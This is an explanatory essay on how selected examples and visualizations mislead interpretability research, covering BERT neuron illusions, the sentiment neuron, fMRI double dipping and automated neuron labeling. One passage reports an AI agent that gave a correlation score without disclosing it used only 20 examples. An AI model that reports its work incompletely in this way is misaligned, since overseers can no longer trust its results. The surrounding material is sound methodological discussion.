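# Compelling Examples and Visualizations as Causes of Premature Confidence in Interpretability Research

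## What interpretability researchers show as evidence and how it is selected

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots. Developers design how a network learns, but they do not write the rules it ends up following, so researchers have to work those out afterwards. Much of the evidence they publish consists of examples, such as a list of sentences, a computed image, a diagram with a few labeled boxes, or a live demonstration. In several well-documented cases, such examples convinced researchers that they understood part of a network, but systematic tests later showed that the claim was narrower than it had looked, or wrong.

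### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network turns its input, say a photograph, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer contains many neurons, small units that each output a single number. That number is the neuron's activation. In the simplest design a neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

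activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Training consists of adjusting the weights until the network's final outputs are good.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that detects cars in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Its weights on features from earlier layers raise its output when a patch of the image has windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a wheel detector and a window detector each output 1 when they find their part and 0 otherwise, the car neuron's weights on them are 0.9 and 0.8, and its constant is −1. A patch with both parts gives 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. A bicycle has wheels but no windows, which gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the neuron outputs zero because the sum is negative. The three detectors and the weights between them form a circuit, a set of components and connections that carries out one behavior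 of the network.

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In the layer after its car detector, the network also spreads its information about cars over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves neurons, and that it works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. For this reason, researchers often study features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in the activations (a weighted combination of neurons or, in the simplest case, a single neuron) that they take to stand for one concept.

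Someone who looked only at the photographs that most strongly activate one of the dog neurons could well see nothing but dogs, label the neuron "dog", and never learn that it also responds to cars.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for linking a feature to a concept. The feature's activation must predict the presence of the concept, and it must be causally relevant to the concept, so that raising or suppressing the feature changes what the model does. Many kinds of evidence bear on only one of these requirements.

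### The kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to produce is a set of top-activating examples. The researcher runs a dataset through the network, sorts the inputs by how strongly they activate a chosen unit (a neuron or feature), and prints the top of the list. These are real inputs, but they show little beyond what activates the unit most strongly on that dataset. Ten sentences out of a million are 0.001% of the data, and the unit may be moderately active on thousands of others for a different reason. What the unit appears to detect can also change with the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that neuron 221 of the language model BERT seemed to detect song titles on one dataset but not on another.

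Instead of searching a dataset, feature visualization uses a program that alters an image step by step to make the unit as active as possible. Olah and colleagues value the method for establishing a causal link, since everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation. But the image need not resemble the network's usual inputs. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) retells researcher Ferenc Huszár's example of an imaginary neuron that responds to random noise. The computed "best" image for this neuron may be a plain gray square, while the images that actually activate it look like static.

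Researchers use diagrams to show how they think units work together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Their diagram shows two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas plus "capital" to Austin, as well as a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. To draw it, they built a stand-in for the model that was easier to interpret, computed which of the stand-in's features had influenced the answer, deleted the weak connections and grouped related features by hand. They describe the resulting diagram as a hypothesis about the real model.

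They then tested it by intervening in the real model. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Such interventions include patching, which replaces an activation with one from another input; steering, which adds a vector to the activations; and editing, which changes the weights. A successful intervention is good evidence that a component affects the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the component means, and it does not rule out other routes to the same behavior. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that an attention head, a part of a language model that moves information between words, can matter to the output, carry readable information and have its removal undone without this being enough to establish its role. Barez and colleagues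 report that steering vectors made from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks. These limits are not visible in a good demonstration such as Golden Gate Claude, a steered chatbot that Anthropic released in 2024. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) remembered it as "delightful" in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

Researchers also present explanations written by a person or another AI model, ranging from a two-word label to several paragraphs. These are easy to read and, in principle, the easiest evidence to test, because a sentence such as "this feature is active on names of capitals" implies whether the feature will be active on any given input. Barez and colleagues propose checking whether people who have read an explanation predict the model's behavior on new inputs better than people who have not. Without such a check, a fluent explanation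 may contain confabulation, meaning statements that are false or unsupported by the activations.

The curve detectors in InceptionV1, neurons that respond to curved lines at a particular angle, show how much work it takes to support a claim about what a neuron does. Few published labels have comparable evidence. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. They computed images that maximize the neurons' activation and examined real images that excite them strongly or moderately. They drew artificial curves with controlled angles and backgrounds. They also rotated images until one neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle responded instead. They used the weights to work out how the network builds the detectors and which later neurons use them. Finally, they set the weights of a replacement by hand and got similar behavior. They still leave open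 the possibility that something else occasionally excites these neurons.

### Where selection enters

Researchers have to choose which units of a model to study, and a modern language model offers a great many. The stand-in model behind the Dallas diagram has 30 million features. Suppose, for illustration, that a meaningless feature had a one-in-a-million chance of looking interpretable by accident. Among 30 million such features, about 30 would look interpretable, which is more than enough examples for a paper. Researchers also choose which behaviors to study, and this creates the same problem. Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about it. They had satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they write that the published cases are successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They found signs of planning ahead in about half of the rhyming poems they examined.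 Most papers don't report how many cases were tried and how many worked, so a reader cannot tell whether a mechanism is common or a lucky find.

After choosing a unit, the researcher decides which dataset to draw inputs from, how many to display, and whether to take them only from the top of the range or also from the middle and bottom. Readers may not be told about these choices. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI agent that repeated a study of how a network predicts acronyms and reported a correlation score for the circuit without disclosing that it had used only the first 20 examples. A second agent, built to check such work, exposed the omission by running the full dataset.

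The same inputs usually support more than one label. Ten photographs of huskies in snow fit "husky", "dog", "snow" and "animals outdoors" equally well. Whoever writes the caption chooses one, and is more likely to choose an interesting label than a dull one, whatever the network is doing. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before they measured the effects of any intervention, so that they could not rename a feature to suit the result. This was a sensible precaution, but the labels could still be wrong, and the researchers describe their own short labels as very rough.

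The last decision is what to put in the first figure. Many readers will remember little else, so authors use it for the cleanest result, while the failures go in an appendix or go unpublished. Even a careful figure leaves out a great deal. The Anthropic paper describes its simplified diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined" and supplies an interactive version of the fuller graphs. Barez and colleagues find that researchers often report results on carefully selected examples and may leave out failure cases and how much of the model the method covers. They add that researchers demonstrate how understandable an explanation is more often than how faithful it is, meaning how well it matches the computation the model performs, and that this rewards explanations that are "persuasive rather than faithful".

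Researchers can make all of these choices in good faith. Leavitt and Morcos note that people who inspect pictures by eye can cherry-pick without intending to, and that a striking graphic makes people feel they understand the network whether or not it represents the network correctly. An example chosen because it looked clear may still be accurate, but readers can't tell from it how many unclear examples there were.

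### Premature confidence

Researchers are prematurely confident when they believe a claim more strongly than the tests available at the time justified. An interpretability illusion is an explanation that looks right on the evidence shown but fails on a wider or different test. It does no harm to a researcher who has reserved judgment.

Nobody can measure what researchers privately believed in 2017 or 2022, so evidence of premature confidence has to be public. It can be a published claim that goes further than the accompanying experiments, wide adoption of the claim by researchers who build on it or repeat it as settled, or a later test that narrowed the claim, preferably one that somebody could have run at the start. Each is weak evidence alone. Papers with modest wording can still leave readers overconfident. In the debate over whether image networks rely only on texture, for example, Olah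 and colleagues say readers often missed the nuance of the original papers.

In 2017 Radford and colleagues reported that one neuron in a text-predicting network, the "sentiment neuron", tracked whether a passage was positive or negative. Leavitt and Morcos cite it among the influential studies that made single neurons an appealing way to explain networks. In 2019 Donnelly and Roegiest switched the neuron off and found that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. The neuron does track sentiment, but the simple inference that the network depends on it did not hold up, since other neurons may carry the same information and compensate for its loss. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this kind of mismatch between what was measured and what is claimed among the field's main failure modes.

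Later revision alone does not prove that anyone was overconfident. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers reverse-engineered small networks trained on group operations, a type of abstract arithmetic. A 2023 explanation gave way to a rival in 2024, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and fitted them into a broader account. This was ordinary science, with detailed work replaced by better work. Whether people were overconfident depends on the tests that existed when they reached their conclusions, and those tests are still limited. Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, rate four common families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and none meets all three standards.

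### What examples are good for

Researchers should still show examples. They need a hypothesis before they can test one, and examples help them form hypotheses about a network with millions of units. Olah and colleagues compare their work to early microscopy, where Robert Hooke's drawings of cells changed biology even though they were qualitative. Visualization has also been useful in practice. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points to Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 developed a method for showing which parts of an image a network relies on and used it to find a classifier that outperformed the best existing one.

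Researchers disagree about how much qualitative evidence can establish. Olah and colleagues consider a computed image and a set of dataset examples together "already quite a strong argument" about a neuron, because the image shows something that causes the neuron to activate and the examples would reveal whether something else does too. Lindsey and colleagues go further and hold that qualitative case studies are ultimately the best way to judge a method's value. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an "indispensable first step" but want much more after it. In their view, finding neurons that respond to curves establishes very little, since such neurons could exist without mattering. A strong hypothesis would be that switching off curve neurons lowers accuracy on round objects, and lowers it more for the neurons that respond to curves more selectively. They would also compare this loss of accuracy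 with the loss from removing curve information spread across many neurons.

In the curve detector work, Olah and colleagues went on to draw artificial curves and rebuild the circuit by hand, which suggests that the two camps are closer in practice than in their stated positions. Problems arise when researchers skip that second stage and treat the examples that suggested a label as proof of it. Ten photographs of cars that activate a neuron are a good reason to guess that it detects cars, but testing the guess requires photographs that played no part in forming it, including many without cars.

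## Top-activating sentences for neurons in BERT

When Google researchers studied single neurons in BERT in 2021, they had some reason to expect clear answers. Over the previous decade, other researchers had found several neurons that seemed to represent recognizable concepts.

### A cat neuron and a sentiment neuron

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network on unlabeled still frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The network learned only to reconstruct each image from its own activations. The researchers then searched it for neurons that responded to faces, human bodies or cats. For cats, they measured how well a simple cutoff on each neuron's activation separated 10,000 pictures of cat faces from 18,409 other pictures. They also published the pictures that activated the best neuron most, along with an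 image computed to activate it, which shows a cat's face.

The image is more convincing than the score. The best neuron classified 74.8% of the pictures correctly, but always answering "no cat" would have scored 64.8%. Le and colleagues also picked the best neuron, and the best of 20 cutoffs for it, on the same pictures they used to report its accuracy. This inflates the result, though probably not by much, since the best neuron in the same network before training reached only 66.0%. So training had produced a neuron that tracks cat faces, though it was wrong about one picture in four. The score also doesn't show whether the network used that neuron for anything.

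The sentiment neuron had much stronger quantitative support. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network with 4,096 neurons to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, then used its activations to classify other reviews as positive or negative. A cutoff on one neuron's activation classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that could use all 4,096 neurons. Radford and colleagues wrote that this small gap suggested that almost all of the network's information about sentiment was in that one neuron. OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), stated this as a fact.

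The demonstrations were appealing too. One colored the text of six reviews red or green as the neuron's value changed from character to character. The six were chosen at random, but only from 100 high-contrast reviews. Another fixed the neuron at a positive or negative value while the network wrote new reviews, and their tone generally matched. Both the paper and the announcement warned that the network did less well on text unlike product reviews.

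Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that the classifier depended little on this neuron. When they retrained it without the neuron, its accuracy fell only from 92.28% to 91.77% on IMDB and rose slightly on a set of short film reviews. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen neurons each, and most of these outperformed a classifier that used only the sentiment neuron.

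Donnelly and Roegiest found the neuron again, with positive and negative swapped, when they trained their own copy of the network, and it took about 100 other neurons to match it. Their deletion test measured what a classifier can read from the network, so it doesn't contradict the text-generation demonstration, in which changing the neuron did change the text. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each short review, the full classifier's accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, little better than chance. The classifier read the network's state after the last character, and that state depended heavily on the last few words.

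### Random directions look meaningful too

Four years before the sentiment neuron, a paper that also had Sutskever among its authors had questioned the usual way of reading neurons. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that most activated single neurons and looked for what they had in common. Then they did the same for random directions, which are random weighted mixtures of all the neurons in a layer. If φ(x) is the list of activations for image x, the two searches are:

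- for neuron i, find the images with the largest φ(x) · eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere
- for a random direction, find the images with the largest φ(x) · v, where v is a list of random weights

The random mixtures of neurons produced rows of images that looked just as alike as those for single neurons, both for handwritten digits and for photographs. One random direction, for instance, picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. If single neurons were special, the random mixtures should have produced unrelated images.

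This evidence was itself a few rows of pictures, without counts or blind ratings. A later measurement, cited in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), found that single neurons in image networks match human concepts more closely than random directions do. Both findings can be true, because neurons may match concepts better on average even if nobody can tell a neuron from a random direction by looking at its top ten images.

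### One neuron, three labels

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues made a similar comparison for text, this time with counts. They took 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions posted on Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 activations of BERT's final layer at a marker placed before the first word. Researchers often use these activations as a summary of the whole sentence. They could then sort the sentences from each source by their activation on any neuron or along any random direction.

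Neuron 221 got its song-title label from the Quora questions that activated it most, which were about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton. The top sentences from the question-answering passages began with dates and reported events, including an air battle over London in September 1940 and a record contract in August 2010. Those from the novels described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone with only the Quora data would probably have called this a song neuron, and more Quora questions might well have confirmed that label.

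To find out how common this was, two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern that at least three of them shared. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating sentences or a random sample.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
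| Top-activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top-activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sample | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators found far fewer patterns in the random samples, so the top-activating sentences really did resemble each other. But they resembled each other just as often for random directions as for neurons, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning. The patterns also changed with the text. Each neuron had about 2.5 different patterns, on average, across the four text collections.

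### Why the patterns appear

The first of three causes that Bolukbasi and colleagues give is that each collection covers only a small part of English. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which collection most sentences came from, so the four collections occupy largely separate regions of activation space. The second cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so sentences on one topic form clusters.

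A small invented example shows how these two causes combine. Suppose BERT had only two neurons, so that each sentence could be plotted as a point with their activations as its coordinates. In a collection of questions, those about songs lie around (9, 2), those about recipes around (3, 7) and those about visas around (5, 1). The questions that activate the first neuron most are all about songs, so it looks like a song neuron. In a collection of encyclopedia sentences, those about battles lie around (8, −4) and those about chemistry around (2, −6), so the same neuron looks like a battle neuron. A random direction can look just as meaningful. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on the two neurons, songs score 0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.0 and recipes score 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.4, so this direction seems to detect recipes. Any direction will seem to detect some topic, because the sentences that score highest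 on it come from a cluster that shares one.

Songs are a local concept in this example because they are found in one place on the map and do not generally become more common as one moves east. A global concept becomes steadily more common in one direction from any starting point. A dataset-level concept does so only within the region that one dataset occupies, so a researcher who has only that dataset will see a real trend that does not hold elsewhere.

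The researchers tested the clustering explanation by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from each top sentence to its nearest neighbor in the full space. The two distributions overlapped more when the annotators had found a pattern. On a scale where 1 would mean identical distributions, the average overlap was 0.026 with a pattern and 0.010 without. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004), but both averages are close to zero, so they seem to be weak support for the conclusion that the patterns come "primarily" from local clusters.

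A few odd sentences were among the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, full of nested quotation marks, was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The 1% of Quora sentences that lay farthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. This may be part of the reason neuron 221 seemed to respond to songs, as its top questions have the same nested quotation marks. It can't be the whole explanation, because the illusion persisted without the outliers.

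The third cause is annotator error. Two of the six annotators found a pattern for only a little over half of the directions they looked at, while another recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions.

BERT does have some global concepts. The researchers sorted the sentences in each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common across the groups. This would happen by chance 1.7% of the time. It happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four collections, which is a small share but far more than chance would produce. The words with the most such trends were mainly common ones such as "can" and "is". These trends can be hard to see in top-activating sentences. If a direction mixes ten global concepts, its top ten sentences might include one for each and appear to have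 nothing in common.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues more broadly that methods that study activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. The song cluster in the example is a case of this. It reflects where the questions lie, but doesn't show that any later computation uses the cluster.

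The BERT study was small. It covered one model and one way of summarizing a sentence, and it examined only the model's final layer in detail, with an informal look at two earlier layers. Six people made the judgments, and only five of the 25 neuron sets came from Quora. The gap between 80% and 14% is too wide for these small samples to explain, but the figure of 2.5 patterns per neuron is rough.

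### Other models and more varied text

Labels depend on the dataset in image networks as well. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used an automatic method to label 123 neurons in a scene-recognition network twice, each time with a different collection of annotated photographs. For 60 of the neurons, the two labels were very different. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. The collections also differ in content, and dogs appear in 12.0% of the pictures in one but 0.5% in the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a label from one collection usually scored below the method's own threshold on the other, which is evidence against the neurons responding to both things.

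Sometimes new inputs show only that a neuron's label was too narrow. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes a "horse racing" neuron for which researchers generated new contexts and found that it responded to racing in general.

One remedy is to draw examples from more varied text. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) took theirs from the Pile, a large dataset of books, code, academic writing and other sources. They also studied only neurons that help predict one particular word, which they expected to behave more consistently. Each set of top examples came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and usually from three to five. They say their approach "may avoid" the illusion, but that the illusion could still occur if a neuron is most active in one kind of text.

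That caution is justified, because pooling texts is different from comparing them. Merging the two collections in the map example leaves the songs, at 9, as the most easterly sentences and drops the battles, at 8, from the list. The merged dataset is diverse, but the single label it gives the neuron is no better than before.

More recent work has moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a large learned set. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to label such features and another to score how well the labels predicted the activations. It repeated this on the Pile, C4 (another collection of general web text), Wikipedia and computer code. Average scores hardly moved on some measures, but the best-scoring features changed. On one measure,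 the top ten on the Pile and the top ten on C4 overlapped less than two random picks would have. On three of the four measures, a new random draw of examples from the same dataset also reshuffled the top ten almost completely, so the choice of dataset was only part of the cause. The wording of the labels stayed similar by automatic measures, so this is not quite what happened with BERT. But a feature can still look well explained on one sample of text and poorly explained on the next, even when both samples are varied.

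Other researchers have changed which examples they collect and how many labels they allow. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that when a feature responds to several things, its label depends largely on which ones appear among the top examples. The paper's method samples from the whole range of activation and groups the examples by the circuits that produced them. *NeuronScope* (2026) gives several labels to a neuron that responds to several patterns. These labels predict activations better than those from methods that explain each neuron in a single pass.

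## Labels tested on the same examples that suggested them

A label can also mislead when a researcher tests it on the same examples that suggested it. Suppose someone reads a neuron's ten top-activating sentences, thinks of a label that fits nine of them, and reports nine out of ten as evidence for the label. This is circular analysis, in which a researcher selects something because it shows an effect, then uses the same data to confirm or measure that effect. Neuroscientists also call it "double dipping", and in 2009 they publicly debated how much of their own work it had undermined.

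### How a worthless label fits nine examples out of ten

Imagine a thousand candidate labels for a neuron, all worthless, each with a probability of one half of fitting any given example. ("Formal writing" and "mentions a person" are broad enough to fit something like half of all sentences.) Ten examples allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of fit and misfit. One pattern has ten fits and ten patterns have nine:

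probability of at least 9 fits in 10 = (1 + 10) / 1,024 ≈ 1.07%

So about eleven of the thousand labels will fit at least nine of the displayed examples by chance. Each of those eleven will fit about five of ten new examples.

A person looking for a theme in ten sentences tries and drops many ideas within seconds, even though nobody writes out a thousand labels. Readers see only the idea the person kept. Real candidate labels overlap and differ in breadth, so the figure of eleven shouldn't be taken literally.

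### The argument in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. An image contains tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and researchers have to choose which ones to report on.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed how much that choice can matter. They scanned people who were looking at pictures of objects and judging either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to select voxels that responded differently between conditions, and only then split the data into one half to train a simple classifier and one half to test it. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgment task with more than 90% accuracy, and it did equally well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

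When they chose the voxels without using the test data, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the judgment task, so the judgment-task finding had been an artifact. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%, still clearly above the 50% expected from guessing, so that finding was real but exaggerated.

The same team checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 (14%) gave too little information to tell. They did not conclude that those papers were wrong, since the distortion could be small or affect only a side result. But they thought circularity, which they called "the error that beautifies results", made papers easier to publish.

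*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) approached the problem through correlations that looked too high. Some studies reported correlations above 0.8 between activity in a brain area and a personality score. Both measurements are noisy, which limits how strongly they can correlate. With typical reliabilities of 0.8 for the questionnaire and 0.7 for the scan, the limit is √(0.8 × 0.7), or just under 0.75, even if the underlying relationship is perfect.

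Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had computed their correlations, and 53 replied. In 28 cases (53%), the researchers had selected voxels because their activity correlated with the behavioral measure, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. To illustrate the effect of this selection, Vul and colleagues compared the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska, with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. The stocks that matched best had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature, a chance result of searching so many stocks. In a simulation with ten subjects and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, the same procedure produced a neat scatterplot. Many of the criticized papers included such plots, presumably to reassure readers that a few unusual people weren't driving the result.

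The paper first circulated as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience" and drew sharp replies. Four researchers whose work it criticized, Jabbi, Keysers, Singer and Stephan, wrote a rebuttal that the blogger The Neurocritic (2009) excerpted in *Voodoo Counterpoint*. They argued that independent laboratories had replicated the same correlations and that major results in the field did not rest on correlations. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager, in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), defended the procedure as a single valid search of the whole brain for reliable correlations. They also argued that noise alone would rarely produce such large correlations at typical sample sizes, and estimated the inflation at only about 0.12.

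In their *Reply to comments* (2009), Vul and colleagues pointed out that even Lieberman's team accepted that the correlations were inflated, but Lieberman's team said the correlations only described the outcome of a significance test. In response, Vul and colleagues cited a paper that had used one to claim that brain activity explained 74% of the variation in a trait, while a questionnaire explained 16%. They also noted that the studies with correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 participants, compared with 18 across all the studies in the sample.

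The critics knew of only one reanalysis with independent data. In that case the correlation fell from about 0.81 to about 0.56, so the share of variation explained (the square of the correlation) fell by roughly half, from 66% to 31%. The effect survived, as the critics would have expected. We can't tell from one case how much the other correlations would have fallen.

Fiedler (2011) argued that the debate was too narrow, because researchers in every field also select the stimuli, tasks and conditions that give them large effects. Interpretability researchers do the same when they choose which sentences to show.

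### How GPT-4 labeled 307,200 neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the labeling of neurons and gave each label a score. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to label every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. Explain. The researchers ran 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and took the 20 that activated a neuron most. They gave GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word) and asked for a short explanation.
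2. Simulate. They gave GPT-4 the explanation and a text without its activations, and asked it to predict the activation on each token.
3. Correlate. They compared the predicted activations with the real ones. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

This was an improvement on reading a list and writing down a theme, because a label could now fail. OpenAI said in its announcement under the same title that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

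The score depends heavily on which texts go into the second step. Most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample of texts may contain no activity to predict. The researchers therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random texts, which were higher than the scores on random texts alone.

A hypothetical neuron shows what the mixture can miss. Suppose it is active on 1,000 of a million excerpts. The 100 that activate it most are about baking, and the other 900 are about chemistry. The million include 400 excerpts about baking, so the neuron is inactive on 300 of them. GPT-4 reads the top 20 excerpts and labels the neuron "baking". That label is wrong about the 900 chemistry excerpts and the 300 inactive baking excerpts, 1,200 in total.

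Suppose a researcher now scores the label on five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. The label fits all five top excerpts, and the chance that the random five include any of the 1,200 errors is about 0.6%, so the label nearly always gets an excellent score. Taking new excerpts from the top 100 would not help, since those are about baking too. Yet over the full million excerpts, the correlation between the label and whether the neuron is active is only 0.16. A random sample would have to be large to reveal this, since even 100,000 excerpts should contain only about 10 on baking that activate the neuron, 30 on baking that don't, and 90 on chemistry that do.

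Bills and colleagues at OpenAI knew of the weakness. They claimed only that a score of 0.8 meant that, according to GPT-4, the label accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", and they warned that high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Their contribution notes credit Leo Gao with finding a "don't stop" neuron and with being the first to notice that explanations were too broad. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, discusses a feature of this kind, which activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" fits every case in which the feature activates, but also many sentences in which it doesn't, and EleutherAI warns that simulation scoring favors such broad labels.

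### Precision and sensitivity

The "baking" label fails in two ways, and each needs its own test. Precision measures whether the neuron or feature activates only on the concept, and sensitivity measures whether it activates on all cases of the concept:

- precision = inputs with the concept that activate the feature ÷ all inputs that activate the feature
- sensitivity = inputs with the concept that activate the feature ÷ all inputs with the concept

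For the baking neuron, precision is 100/1,000, or 10%, and sensitivity is 100/400, or 25%. Its top 20 excerpts suggest a precision of 100%, because they leave out the weaker activations. They can't be used to estimate sensitivity, because they include only inputs that activated the neuron.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured the sensitivity and precision of 300 of the GPT-4 labels that had scored at least 0.8. To test sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. To test precision, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them.

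The neurons activated on 64% of the cases that their labels described (precision), and the labels covered only 50% of the passages that activated the neurons (recall). The neuron labeled "days of the week", for example, responded to a Wednesday but not to a Thursday. The labels' combined score was 0.56, compared with zero when Huang and colleagues paired labels with neurons at random. Among these 300 labels, a higher GPT-4 score did not go with a better result, which is partly to be expected because all of them had scored between 0.8 and 1.

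Rare phrases count as much as common ones in GPT-3.5's lists, so a neuron that misses only unusual cases looks worse than it would on a random page. The 64% is therefore not a rate for ordinary text, but the lists are a reasonable way to test whether the label is true as written.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL used the neurons as the labels implied. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a neuron labeled "years" carries the year, replacing its activation with the one from a prompt about another year should change the answer to match that prompt. They found little or no causal effect in tests of this type. As with the sentiment neuron, other neurons may carry the same information, so a label could correctly describe what activates a neuron and still fail this test. But someone who relied on these labels to edit the model would probably have changed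 its behavior very little.

In another comparison, they trained a simple classifier on the activations of several neurons to predict whether a label applied. It scored 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose own labels were closest in meaning to that label and 0.69 with 16 random neurons, so the labels hardly helped to find the right neurons.

### Features that miss cases of their own concept

A low sensitivity score can mean that the label is too broad or that the feature activates inconsistently on similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these explanations by leaving out the label. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a sparse autoencoder feature, asked for ten similar new ones, and counted how many of these activated it. In early trials they also included automated descriptions, but the new texts activated the features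 less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

Most features did well. Of 1,347 features that an automatic test had rated highly interpretable (at least 0.9), 82 (6%) activated on no more than half of the new texts and 23 (2%) on no more than a fifth. These rates are reassuring for a typical feature, but less so for a safety monitor that relies on one feature for "harmful requests". They can't be applied to the whole autoencoder because the researchers had discarded about four fifths of their original sample, mostly features that were too rare or that did not respond reliably to shortened versions of their own examples.

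Tian and colleagues checked whether the failures occurred because GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations. They mixed 62 of the failed texts with real activating texts and unrelated ones, and asked people who didn't know which were which to judge them. The judges called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, and gave the same verdict on 83% of the real ones. So most of the failures were due to the features rather than the imitations. Average sensitivity was also lower in wider autoencoders, which have more features. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a narrow feature can displace a broad one. For example, a "math" feature can stay inactive on algebra because an "algebra" feature is active instead.

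How coherent a feature looks also depends on how strongly the chosen examples activate it. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) acted as the human judges in a test that asked them to pick out the one text in five that didn't activate a feature. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They averaged 64% when the other four texts came from the full range of activation strengths, and 78% when all four came from the top of that range. The weaker activations were still far from meaningless, but anyone who looked only at the strongest would have thought the features clearer than they were. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) offers guidelines for writing labels that hold over a wider range of activating texts. AI agents that label features can also write their own test inputs.

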